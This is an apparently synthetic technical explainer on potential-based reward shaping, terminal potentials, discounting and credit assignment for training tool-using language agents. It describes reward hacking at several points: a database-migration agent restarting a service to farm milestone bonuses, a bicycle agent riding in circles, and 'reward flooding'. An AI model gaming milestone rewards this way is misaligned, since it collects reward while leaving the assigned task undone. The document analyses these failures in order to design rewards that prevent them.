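# Potential functions and reward machines for milestone rewards in language-agent training

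## What are milestone rewards for language agents, and how do they go wrong?

A language agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on a task. It runs commands, edits files or queries databases, reads the results and chooses its next step. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training algorithm reinforces the behaviour that led to higher rewards. On short tasks, a single reward at the end is often enough. On tasks that take dozens of steps, most attempts fail, so developers also give milestone rewards for intermediate results, such as a file in the right format, a test that passes or a service that runs. Milestone rewards can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also train an agent to collect them without finishing the task. Older reinforcement-learning research offers two constructions that address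 this risk. Potential functions assign each situation a number for how far along the task it is, and reward machines are small automata that record what has already happened.

### How an agent learns from rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The agent starts with written instructions and a workspace, which consists of the files, databases and services it acts on. In each turn, the model writes some text that usually ends in a tool call. The tool runs and may change the workspace, and its output is added to the transcript, the full text of the rollout so far. The model then writes its next turn from that transcript. The rollout ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of turns or tokens. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) allowed 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per rollout. After submission, a program called the verifier inspects the workspace and gives an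 outcome reward of 1 if the whole task is complete and 0 otherwise. In *TEV*, an agent that finishes the work but never submits it gets 0.

Theorists describe this loop as a Markov decision process. A state is everything that bears on what can happen next, which for a language agent means the workspace together with the transcript. An action is one turn of text and tool use. Each action leads to a new state and a reward rₜ, which is often 0. The policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state, and here the policy is the model itself. The return of a rollout is the sum

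r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Hu and colleagues set γ = 1, so that a success on turn 60 counts as much as a success on turn 10.

Most training of this kind uses policy gradients. The algorithm samples rollouts and adjusts the model's parameters θ along the sum, over turns, of Â · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ). The gradient term is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable. The advantage Â estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

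Everything then depends on what "expected" means. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes the expectation from other attempts at the same task. The policy makes G rollouts of one task with rewards R₁ to R_G, and rollout i gets the group-relative advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / (std(R₁, …, R_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the basic form every turn of the rollout receives this one number.

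### Why outcome rewards starve long tasks

If all G rollouts fail, every Rᵢ is 0, so the mean and every advantage are 0 too. The group takes as much computing time as any other but contributes nothing to the update. If a policy solves the task with probability p and attempts are independent, the share of all-fail groups is (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. These values of p are realistic, since Hu and colleagues put the success rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower. Using 24 rollouts per task, as they did, lowers the share at p = 0.05 to 29% but requires three times as much sampling.

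A group with a single success is only slightly more useful. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, about 28% of groups have exactly one success, and fewer than 6% have two or more. In a group with one success, the formula gives the winner an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven losers about −0.38. A rollout that failed only at the last step gets the same −0.38 as one that never opened the right file.

Hu and colleagues show how much rollouts can differ even when all of them fail. In eight rollouts, a trained 27-billion-parameter model tried to rebuild a retail data warehouse. In two it submitted an incomplete warehouse, in five it ran out of tokens, and in one it built the complete warehouse but never submitted it. Under outcome reward, all eight scored 0.

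Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the same loss of learning signal over a whole training run. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object. It solved 76.7% of the tasks whose shortest solution takes at most four steps, and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. During training, 39–47% of rollouts completed at least one milestone and then failed the task, while full successes stayed below 27%. They conclude that more than 73% of the samples give no learning signal. This is a slight overstatement, because a failure gets a negative advantage when its group includes a success. But GRPO certainly discards the difference between a failed rollout that got halfway and one that made no progress.

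Wang and colleagues found a second problem in the groups that do produce a signal. Every turn is credited with the outcome of its whole rollout, so a sensible early action gets a positive advantage when the later turns go well and a negative one when they do not. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that different rollouts had taken in identical states received advantages of opposite sign, so much of the gradient cancels out.

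Both problems have the same obvious remedy, which is to reward the part of the work that the agent did complete.

### Three signals of partial progress

Developers get such a reward mainly from three sources. One is a count of milestones, which are intermediate results that a program or a judge can recognise as reached or not. Wang and colleagues use a detector that returns 1 when a step of the rollout completes a subgoal, such as picking up or heating the object in ALFWorld, or moving to a page closer to the required product in WebShop, a simulated online store. Their method splits each rollout at these points and rewards the turns that led up to a milestone, with more for the turns closest to it. On the long ALFWorld tasks, it succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The method also changes how the trainer computes advantages, so the gain does not come from the milestone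 rewards alone. Where an environment has no such detector, a trainer can try to infer milestones from the rollouts, as *MileGPO* (2026) does. It assumes that not every state along a successful rollout marks real progress.

Software tasks come with a ready-made reward, the fraction of tests that pass. If a repair has to satisfy 20 tests and 14 pass, the reward is 0.7. SETA, a collection of about 4,500 terminal tasks, uses this reward. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of training sets, the other five outside collections use pass or fail.

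The remaining source is the state check, a program that inspects the workspace and reports whether some condition currently holds. Hu and colleagues generate each task from a complete correct answer that stays hidden from the agent. Their scoring program can therefore compare the workspace with the correct intermediate results after every turn and give a progress score between 0 and 1. This score is much more informative than a test suite for the finished product, but someone has to build the hidden answer first.

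Each of these measures the agent's progress, but a trainer still has to choose when to give reward based on that measurement: at the end of the rollout, at every turn, or whenever the measurement changes. Most problems with milestone rewards come from that choice.

### How the payments go wrong

Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new schema, the layout of its tables and columns. The service that uses the database is switched off when the rollout begins. After every turn a program runs three state checks:

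- A: a backup of the old data exists.
- B: the database has the new schema.
- C: the service answers a test request.

All three are false at the start. The service also runs on the old schema, so C can become true while B is still false. The agent has 60 turns. When it submits, a verifier whose code it cannot read compares the migrated data with the correct result and gives the outcome reward.

The simplest milestone reward gives 1/3 whenever a check turns from false to true. An agent that makes the backup, migrates the schema, starts the service and submits gets 3 × 1/3 from the checks and 1 from the verifier, for a total of 2. Another agent starts the service on the old schema in turn 1, stops it in turn 2, starts it again in turn 3, and repeats this until the turns run out. It gets 1/3 for each start, so in 60 turns it makes 30 starts and collects 10, with no backup, migration or submission.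 Its total reward is limited only by the turn budget, and doubling the budget doubles the reward. Discounting also limits the total, but the limit is too high to prevent the problem. With γ = 0.99, restarting the service forever has a discounted return of (1/3) / (1 − 0.99²), about 16.8, while completing the task returns less than 2.

An agent can drift into this without planning to. Restarting a service is ordinary maintenance, and some rollouts will contain a restart by chance. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group complete the migration, and one happens to restart the service once more than the others. Seven have reward 2 and one has 2.33. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages don't depend on how small that difference is. The rollout with the extra restart gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, the same values as when one rollout succeeds and seven fail. The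 update then makes restarts more frequent in the next batch.

The oldest well-known case of this failure is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Shaping, a term borrowed from behavioural psychology, means giving extra reward to guide a learner towards a task it would seldom complete by chance. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

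Klassen's seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simplified version of the bicycle case. The bicycle moves along a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and each move towards the goal has a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Together they add up to 1 and can be repeated indefinitely, while the 100 is received only once. Given enough time, moving back and forth is the better policy, and a learner that finds it has maximised its reward correctly. The slides present a 1999 paper of the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell, who traced several well-known "bugs" of this sort to extra rewards that were not differences in a potential.

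Language agents have a similar problem when a trainer rewards a condition at every turn in which it holds. In the migration example, an agent with all three checks true would receive 1 per turn for doing nothing, the same reward the verifier gives for finishing the job, and submitting would end these rewards. Hu and colleagues tried this type of reward on a 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding each turn with the workspace's current progress score. Rollouts were longer, and more of them ran out of tokens before submission, than under their own scheme, which rewards changes in the score. The effect on final ability was small. Both versions reached a mean graded score of 0.29 on 18 evaluation tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in five tries was 0.06 with the per-turn reward and 0.11 with their own scheme, a gap of about one task. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in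 behaviour than for a loss of skill.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, call the general pattern reward flooding, in which bonuses pile up while the agent fails the task. They had a language model write reward functions for small agents in grid worlds, with tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Their heuristic warning rule flags a reward function if the average reward exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. In one world, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra reward and 97.6% of the time after several rounds of correction to the reward function. In another, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2% with a reward function written in a single attempt, although results there varied by around 20 points between training runs. These are not language agents, and the numbers may not carry over, but they give an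 idea of how much a reward function can help or hurt.

Rewarding each milestone only once stops the restart loop, but an agent could still make the backup, collect its 1/3 reward, and keep that reward after deleting the backup a few turns later to free disk space. The reward function should therefore penalize lost progress and give nothing for repeated steps.

The size of the penalty matters too. If the agent loses less than 1/3 when it stops the service, it can still gain reward by repeatedly stopping and restarting it. If it loses more, the trainer is penalising a step that a sound migration may require, since administrators often have to stop a service before they change the tables it uses. The penalty for losing a milestone therefore has to equal the reward for reaching it, with a small correction when γ is below 1. A reward built from differences in a potential has this property. However,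 a potential computed from these three checks can't distinguish an agent that changed the tables while the service was running from one that migrated first and started the service afterwards, because both end with the same checks true. To favour the right order, the reward has to depend on some of the rollout's history, which a reward machine tracks.

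## What does paying for changes in a potential guarantee?

For the database migration, a natural potential function Φ is the share of state checks that are currently true. It is 0 at the start, 1/3 once a backup exists, and 1 when all three checks hold. Each turn takes the agent from a state s to a state s′, and the trainer adds the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward from the task itself. With γ = 1, making the backup gives +1/3 and deleting it gives −1/3.

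Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if the added reward is a difference in a potential Φ, the same policies are optimal with and without it. This property is called policy invariance, and it holds for any Φ, including a badly chosen one. They also proved that for any added reward that is not such a difference, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the added reward is optimal for the task. This is the second result as *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it.

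The theorem assumes a finite set of states and a discount factor γ below 1. For γ = 1, Klassen explains that the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a single absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which gives no further reward.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof follows one quantity, Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

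Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task reward and E averages over the possible next states s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it.

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

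Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two terms after R are exactly the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂ for Q\* − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of a task whose reward is R + F. The equation has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal value function of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

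Klassen adds that shaping also lowers any fixed policy's expected return from a state s by Φ(s). This is useful because no trained language model reaches the optimal policy. If one model completes the migration in 40% of rollouts and another in 30%, the gap between their expected returns is 0.1 with or without the shaping reward.

### The sum over a rollout

Adding up the shaping rewards of a single rollout leads to the same result. Suppose the rollout passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

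[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. For a rollout of T turns, the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This cancellation is called telescoping. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates it to conservative forces in physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the route between them.

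Without discounting, as is usual for language agents, the sum becomes Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). All rollouts of a task start from the same state, so the starting potential cannot affect what the agent learns to do. The final potential can affect it because the agent's actions determine where the rollout ends. In an endless task with γ below 1, the final potential's contribution shrinks toward zero as T grows. With γ = 1 it doesn't shrink, and even with γ = 0.99 its weight after 60 turns is still about 0.55.

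Policy invariance therefore requires more than a sum that depends only on the endpoints. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) trains a policy to place capacitors on a chip, with a potential that is higher when the capacitors are close to a measuring point and spread apart. It derives policy invariance from the dependence on endpoints. But every finished layout is a different endpoint, so if finished layouts keep their potentials, the policy gets extra reward for layouts that score well on Φ, whether or not they perform better electrically.

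### The final potential has to be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example that has two goals. From a state with Φ = 0, the agent can end the task at g₁, where the task reward is 0, or at g₂, where it is 100. The potential is 1000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so g₁ is the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With γ = 1, the agent receives 1000 for g₁ and 110 for g₂.

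Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to zero for the state in which a rollout ends, whatever value the potential function would otherwise give it. The shaping rewards of every rollout then add up to −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. The last turn's shaping reward is −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels the potential the agent had built up.

Giving no shaping reward on the last turn is not equivalent, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends one state earlier, at Φ(s_{T−1}), and the agent can choose that state too. Grześ recommended this in earlier work, then explained in his 2017 paper why it fails. A training loop makes this mistake if it computes Φ after every tool call but skips the submission.

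With γ = 1, the potential at final states could be any constant, provided that all final states share it. This condition is easy to overlook in the original theorem because its undiscounted version has a single absorbing state. A language agent's rollouts, however, end in thousands of different workspaces, whose potentials may differ. With γ below 1, even a shared constant C would leave a term γ^T C in the sum, which depends on the length of the rollout. Setting the potential to zero at every final state avoids both problems.

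A learned potential is not automatically zero in final states, so the trainer has to set it to zero there, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for simulated robot tasks. They learn Φ from a model's preferences between pairs of images and replace it with 0 when the task ends. They also cap Φ at 0.9 so that the last step, which earns 1 for reaching the goal, still has a positive reward after shaping takes back Φ. In the migration, Φ is 1 just before submission, so a correct submission gets 1 from the verifier and −1 from shaping, for a total of 0. The return of the whole rollout is still correct, but the turn that completes the task gets the same reward as an idle one. Multiplying Φ by 0.9 would give that turn a reward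 of 0.1.

Some training schemes deliberately don't subtract the final potential at the end of a rollout. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, gives +0.1 for each successful tool call and −0.1 for each failed one. Apart from the discount, these rewards are changes in a potential equal to 0.1 × (successful calls − failed calls) so far. Because the final value isn't subtracted, a failed rollout with 30 successful but useless calls keeps a reward of 3 before discounting. Failed rollouts get different rewards, so a group in which every rollout fails still produces a learning signal, but the invariance guarantee no longer holds.

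### Time limits and token limits

Many rollouts end because the agent runs out of turns or tokens. Grześ treats these cut-offs like any other ending and sets Φ = 0 for the last state. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in rollouts that continue past it. *Agentic In-Context Learning (2026)* defines the potential as a function of the interaction history and the turn number that is zero after the last permitted turn.

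Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, instead let the last state keep its ordinary potential when time runs out. Their agents have 324 steps to cross a small grid with obstacles. With γ = 0.99, running out of time leaves 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, of that potential in the sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar accept this as a small error. With γ = 1, the whole potential would remain.

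The right value for Φ at a cut-off depends on how the trainer scores the unfinished rollout. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to estimate future returns. When a rollout is cut off, PPO can add the critic's estimate as though the task continued. In the shaped task, the correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the value without shaping. The −Φ(s_T) term cancels the potential left over from the sum of shaping rewards, so Φ should keep its ordinary value in this case.

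GRPO has no critic, and for a language agent the limit is usually part of the task, because unsubmitted work gets an outcome reward of 0. In that case, the trainer has to subtract the last potential on the final turn before the cut-off. Without this subtraction, an agent that makes all three checks true but never submits gets a reward of 1, the same as an agent that submits correct work.

### The migration turn by turn

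Suppose the agent completes the migration, restarts the service once without needing to, and submits. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are:

| Turn | Action | Φ afterwards | Shaping reward | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes the backup | 1/3 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | migrates the schema | 2/3 | +1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | starts the service | 1 | +1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | stops the service | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
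| 5 | starts the service again | 1 | +1/3 | 1 |
| 6 | submits | 0 (final state) | −1 | 0 |

All three checks are still true after turn 6, but the potential is zero because the rollout has ended. The return is therefore the verifier's reward alone, which is 1 if the migration is correct and 0 otherwise. The simple scheme that gives 1/3 whenever a check turns true would have added 4/3 on this rollout, including 1/3 from the needless restart.

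### Loops

A loop is a stretch of a rollout that returns to the state where it began. If it takes L turns and starts in state s, telescoping gives a discounted total of

γ^L Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^L)Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is zero. The agent that spends 60 turns starting and stopping the service gets +1/3 thirty times and −1/3 thirty times, so it ends with 0 instead of the 10 it got under the simple scheme. With γ = 0.99 and all checks true, restarting the service lowers its total by about 0.02. If the potential is negative, a loop has a small positive total, but repeating it forever cannot add more than −Φ(s), which the agent would also get by going from s to the end of the task by any other route.

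The simplified bicycle from Klassen's slides works the same way. With a potential that rises by 3 with every position towards the goal, the reward is −1 + 3 = 2 for a step forward and −1 − 3 = −4 for a step back. Going forward and back now gives a total reward of −2, the same as two moves in the original task.

This guarantee depends on the shaping reward being negative when Φ falls. Suppose the trainer rewards rises in Φ but doesn't penalize falls. Φ ends a loop where it began, so its rises and falls are equal in total, and the agent is rewarded for the rises every time around. Restarting the service lowers Φ by 1/3 and then raises it by 1/3, so each restart gives the agent a reward of 1/3.

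Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this variant on their grids, with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. By their calculation, an agent that keeps stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells has a discounted return of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every evaluation episode. When they used the same distances as a proper potential difference, 17 of 20 runs learned to reach the goal at least some of the time. Without any shaping, 19 of 20 did. In this experiment, the subtraction prevented the total failure, but the potential didn't help the agent learn.

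### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The shaping rewards telescope, so their total is the same on every route from a given state to the end of the task. If an added reward gives two such routes different totals, one can construct a task in which the difference makes the worse route receive more total reward.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the theorem to several players and model their proof on the original. It needs only three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where the task is over, or go there through s₂. Let Δ be the additional bonus for taking the detour:

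Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If F is a potential difference and Φ(s₃) = 0, the terms cancel and Δ is zero. If F is not a potential difference, Δ is nonzero for some choice of states. Suppose Δ is positive, and let the task give a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 without the bonus, but the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. If Δ is negative, the same task rewards make the detour better without the bonus and the direct route better with it.

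In the migration example, an agent with all three checks true can submit at once or restart the service first. If the trainer rewards only increases in Φ, the restart adds 1/3. Suppose the verifier deducts 1/6 from the outcome reward for unnecessary downtime. An agent that maximises its total reward will still restart the service, because it gains 1/3 and loses 1/6.

This argument fixes the bonus first and then chooses an environment in which it fails. A trainer who already knows the environment has a wider choice of bonuses. Grześ notes that an added reward with the same expected value for every action in every state would also leave the policy unchanged, but finding one requires the exact transition probabilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the reward changes that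 preserve the optimal policies of a given task, a wider set than potential differences.

Partial knowledge of the environment does not help much, though. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows only that some transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a grid. For endless tasks with γ below 1, they prove that differences in a bounded potential are still the only added rewards that are always safe. The proof assumes that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent can have a separate action for each. Developers who train one agent on thousands of generated tasks are in a similar position, because they can't work out the transition probabilities of each task.

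An added reward that isn't a change in a potential may still be harmless in a particular task. For instance, an agent can't loop to collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly. But Wang and colleagues, in their study of reward functions written by a language model, note that such a bonus can still change which rollouts score highest.

### Using one discount and one potential

Telescoping also requires the discount in the shaping reward to match the discount in the return. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on a model of output length, lists this among its assumptions, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* has the same requirement. The requirement is easy to violate because textbook formulas and reinforcement-learning libraries often use γ = 0.99, while language-agent trainers usually sum rewards without a discount.

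In that combination, each turn adds 0.99 times the new potential, and the next turn subtracts all of it. One per cent of Φ is lost per turn. Summed over the rollout, the shaping rewards are

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (γ − 1)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)]

When the potential is zero at both ends, only the last term remains. An agent that spends 50 turns at Φ = 0.7 gets −0.01 × 50 × 0.7 = −0.35, a penalty more than a third the size of the outcome reward.

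This penalizes early progress. Suppose two agents both complete the migration. One reaches Φ = 2/3 early and stays there for 50 turns, while the other works in a different order and stays there for only 10. Ignoring the few turns spent at other values, the first loses 0.33 and the second 0.07. The effect is worse when every rollout in a group fails. A rollout that makes two checks true and then gets stuck has a negative total, while one that does nothing gets 0, so GRPO reinforces doing nothing.

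A negative potential makes the shaping reward for staying in place positive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar define Φ as minus the remaining distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. At the starting distance, their agent collects up to 0.01 per step, even if it only turns on the spot. An agent that waits there for all 324 steps would collect 3.24 without discounting, while a successful 20-step episode collects about 0.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar discount returns with the same γ as in the shaping reward, so the guarantee holds for their objective. Training on undiscounted returns with the same formula would make waiting the best policy.

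The opposite mismatch rewards delay. Suppose the trainer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but discounts returns with γ = 0.99. An agent that rises to Φ = 0.7 on its first turn and ends the task 50 turns later gets +0.7 at once and −0.7 at the end, when the potential returns to zero. Discounting shrinks that final penalty to 0.42, so the agent gains 0.28, and it would gain more by waiting longer. Wang and colleagues report that the reward functions in their study do not enforce the discount correction, and they claim no policy invariance for them. If γ = 1 in both the shaping term and the return, the plain difference is the correct formula.

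The potential added when the agent reaches a state must also equal the potential subtracted on the next turn. *Length Value Model* warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy trains. Müller and Kudenko update theirs during training, relying on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows potentials to vary over time. The two positions are compatible because, in the time-varying version, each turn still subtracts the same value that the previous turn added. A language model that judges progress may score a state 0.6 when first queried and 0.5 when queried again. The shaping rewards then include 0.1 that the agent did not earn. Storing the first score and using it for both turns restores the cancellation.

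## If the shaping terms cancel over an episode, what do they change?

When the terminal potential is zero and γ = 1, the shaping rewards of every rollout add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Depending on how the trainer divides rewards among the turns, the same potential can have no effect on training or can train a different policy. The division determines each turn's credit, the number that multiplies the turn's gradient term in the policy-gradient update. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the update with a credit for each token, because a language model's turn is a sequence of tokens and each token counts as an action.

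### One score for the whole rollout

Plain GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same credit, computed from the rollout's total reward. Shaping changes the total of rollout i from Rᵢ to Rᵢ − Φ(s₀). All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the group mean falls by Φ(s₀) too:

(Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (mean(R) − Φ(s₀)) = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every advantage is the same as without shaping, and so is the update.

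A group in which every attempt fails therefore still contributes nothing to training. Suppose eight attempts at the database migration fail, some with all three checks true and some with no work done. Every shaped total is 0, so the model learns nothing from the checks, even though the trainer ran them after every turn. If the potential comes from a judge model that scores the same starting state 0.1 in one rollout and 0.2 in another, the totals differ, but only because the judge's scores are inconsistent.

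Plain GRPO can learn from progress only if some of the potential remains in the total reward, so Hu and colleagues keep the final potential in the sum. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for single answers. Its shaping rewards reduce to a bonus for the finished response, so the trainer never has to score the sentences in between. GRPO can learn from this bonus because it differs between responses, but that difference also violates the condition that the terminal potential be zero.

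### Credit for what came afterwards

An action cannot influence rewards that arrived before it, so many trainers credit each turn with its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that turn to the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the causality trick and notes that leaving out the earlier rewards lowers the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value.

Let Gₜ be the return-to-go of turn t from task rewards alone. With shaping, the credit becomes

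Gₜ + [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + [Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives the same result with discounting. The result also holds when Φ depends on the whole interaction history, as in *Agentic In-Context Learning*.

Shaping thus subtracts Φ(sₜ) from the credit of turn t. A number that a trainer subtracts from the return in this way is called a baseline, and its average effect on the update is zero. To see why, take the average of the subtracted term over the actions available in a state s:

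Σₐ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1 for any model parameters. The result holds whether the potential is good or useless.

The shaping terms change individual updates by changing the credit each turn gets. Suppose the agent makes the backup, migrates the schema, starts the service and submits, and the potentials before these four turns are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the verifier accepts the work, the turns get credits of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If it rejects the work, they get 0, −1/3, −2/3 and −1. Without shaping, all four turns would get 1 after a success and 0 after a failure.

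Whether these credits are less noisy depends on how well Φ predicts success. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, as a near-optimal baseline for reducing variance. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of submissions made with all three checks true, however the model words the submission turn. The correct average update for that turn is then zero, and the variance of the trainer's actual update is proportional to the mean squared credit. Without shaping, the mean squared credit is 0.30. It falls to 0.21 if Φ is 0.3, the true chance of success, and rises to 0.70 if Φ is 1, the share of checks that hold. A potential that overstates how close the agent is to success makes learning noisier, even though it introduces no bias.

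In a group where every rollout fails, a rollout that made the backup and then got stuck gets a credit of 0 for making the backup and −1/3 for each later turn. The group now produces an update, but the update does not reinforce making the backup. If the policy has no chance of success from any state, the expected update is exactly zero, and the non-zero updates from single groups are noise. Return-to-go credit with a proper potential can reduce the variance of a weak learning signal, but it cannot create a signal when the outcome reward provides none.

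The derivation takes Φ(s) out of the sum over actions, which is possible only if Φ(s) does not depend on the next action. Schulman and colleagues allow a baseline to depend on anything that happened before the action. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* gives the corresponding condition for language models and warns that violating it biases the gradient and can produce a worse policy.

A judge model that scores every state after reading the finished transcript violates the condition. Suppose that from some state the agent either runs a last test or submits at once, with equal probability, and succeeds half the time either way, so the average update should be zero. The judge gives the state 0.6 when a test followed and 0.2 when it didn't. The average credit is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for testing and 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 for submitting. Training makes the agent skip the test, although the judge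 gave the state a higher score when the agent ran it.

The trainer may change Φ between batches. Return-to-go credit stays unbiased as long as the trainer fixes Φ before sampling each batch and uses it for the whole batch.

Language-agent trainers use return-to-go credit, but often with step rewards that are not changes in a potential. For example, *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) scores how the agent uses the evidence it retrieves, then sums these scores and the outcome reward into a discounted return for each turn. These scores don't cancel over an episode, so the baseline argument does not apply to them.

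### A learned critic

With a critic V, PPO and related methods compute credit from the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which measures how much better a turn went than the critic expected. For a turn from s to s′ with reward r and γ = 1, it is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Generalized advantage estimation (Schulman et al.) gives turn t the credit δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is between 0 and 1. This sum equals Gₜ − V(sₜ), the return-to-go with the critic as baseline, when λ = 1, and only the turn's own TD error, δₜ, when λ = 0.

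For the shaped task, the correct critic is V − Φ. Its TD error is

r + [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + V(s′) − V(s) = δ

Every TD error is unchanged, so the credits are unchanged too, for any λ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar list the conditions for this: a terminal potential of zero, correct critic estimates at time limits, and no rescaling of rewards.

A shaped critic starts with arbitrary parameters and has to learn V − Φ from data. If it initially outputs 0 everywhere, it makes the same predictions as an unshaped critic that starts with V = Φ, so shaping gives the learner an initial estimate of how good each state is. Wiewiora (2011) proves that this equivalence is exact for tabular learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003.

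The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and, after each step, moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The first agent receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀, while the second receives none and starts from Q₀ + Φ. Given the same sequence of experiences, both change their entries by the same amounts. The proof is by induction, starting from the point where neither table has changed. If the changes so far agree, the next changes also agree, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) appears in the first agent's correction as a reward and in the second agent's because of its starting values.

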